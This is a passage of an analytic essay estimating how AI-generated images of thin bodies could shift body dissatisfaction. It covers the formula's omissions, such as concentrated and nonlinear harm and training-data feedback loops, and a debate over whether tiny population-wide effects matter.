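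The first two inputs are also guesses, but researchers could measure them fairly quickly, whereas measuring *f* would take years. They could count the generated people in a week of volunteers' screen recordings, although they would need a better detector than the one in the campaign study. To estimate *t*, they could ask organisations that now generate pictures to share their older ones, and compare the bodies in the two sets. The value of *t* could turn out to be negative, for example if a company followed the Levi's plan and replaced thin models with larger generated ones.

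The formula includes every generated body, whatever the reason for its size. An estimate of the effect of defaults alone would leave out the bodies that someone made thin on purpose. If those were half of the total and all else stayed equal, both shifts would halve, to 0.0009 and 0.075.

### What the formula leaves out

The same average shift in dissatisfaction can push more people above the threshold if heavy exposure is concentrated among vulnerable people. If everyone shifts by 0.02 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises by about 0.35 percentage points. Now suppose the whole effect falls on 5% of people, who each shift by 0.4 standard deviations and start out one standard deviation more dissatisfied than average. The share of this group above the threshold rises from about 39% to 55%, which raises the share of the whole population by 0.8 percentage points, more than twice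 as much as when everyone shifts equally.

The formula also assumes that seeing twice as many thin bodies does twice the harm. But each additional one may add less harm, since most people already see plenty of them. Suppose the effect grows with the square root of the share of thin bodies in what someone sees. Going from 60% to 66% would then raise it by about 0.04 units, while going from zero to 6% would raise it by 0.24. On that assumption, generated pictures would most affect people who now see few idealised bodies, such as young children or the Nicaraguan villagers without television. Harm could also grow faster as the share rises, for example if a girl felt little pressure until nearly everyone in her feed was thin.

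Changed norms are missing too. The formula covers only how viewers feel about their own bodies, not how they judge or treat other people.

Finally, generated images can end up in the training data of later models. Suppose 20% of real photographs show larger bodies, and each generator shows them half as often as they appear in its training data. A first model trained only on real photographs would show larger bodies in 10% of its images. If the next model trained on an equal mix of real photographs and the first model's images, larger bodies would make up 15% of its training data and 7.5% of its output. If developers kept using an equal mix of real photographs and the previous model's images, the output would settle at about 6.7%. If they trained each model only on the previous one's output, the share would keep halving. The feedback that Thibodeau fears is possible, but how far it goes depends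 on how many real photographs developers keep using and whether they correct the skew.

### Can a tiny average effect matter?

People who take small effects seriously can point to the number of viewers. Even the shift of 0.0018 would put about 30,000 more people above the threshold in a population of 100 million. It would also add to pressure from advertising, friends and family, and a little more pressure may be enough to push someone already close to the threshold over it. Even a small harm can be worth preventing if prevention costs little. One developer can change a default for millions of users at once, whereas treating 30,000 people would be expensive.

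Sceptics can reply that the 30,000 is partly an artefact of using a threshold. On the student questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 28, a shift of 0.0018 standard deviations is about a hundredth of a point. A woman who crosses the threshold because of that shift was already very close to it and would feel practically the same as before. Any influence on a large enough population produces a large count in this way, including influences nobody would think of regulating.

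They can also object that no realistic study could confirm such an effect. An experiment would need about 4.8 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and even in much smaller studies, small errors in the assumptions would matter more than chance. If generated people were slightly larger than the models they replaced, the same multiplication would give 30,000 fewer people above the threshold.

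The sceptics have the better argument about the first scenario, because a large audience multiplies an error as much as an effect. Their argument doesn't work for the second, in which the average woman's score would worsen by about one point and a trial with 700 people in each group could detect the change. It is also weaker if the harm falls mainly on a small group, since a person might well notice a shift of 0.4 standard deviations.
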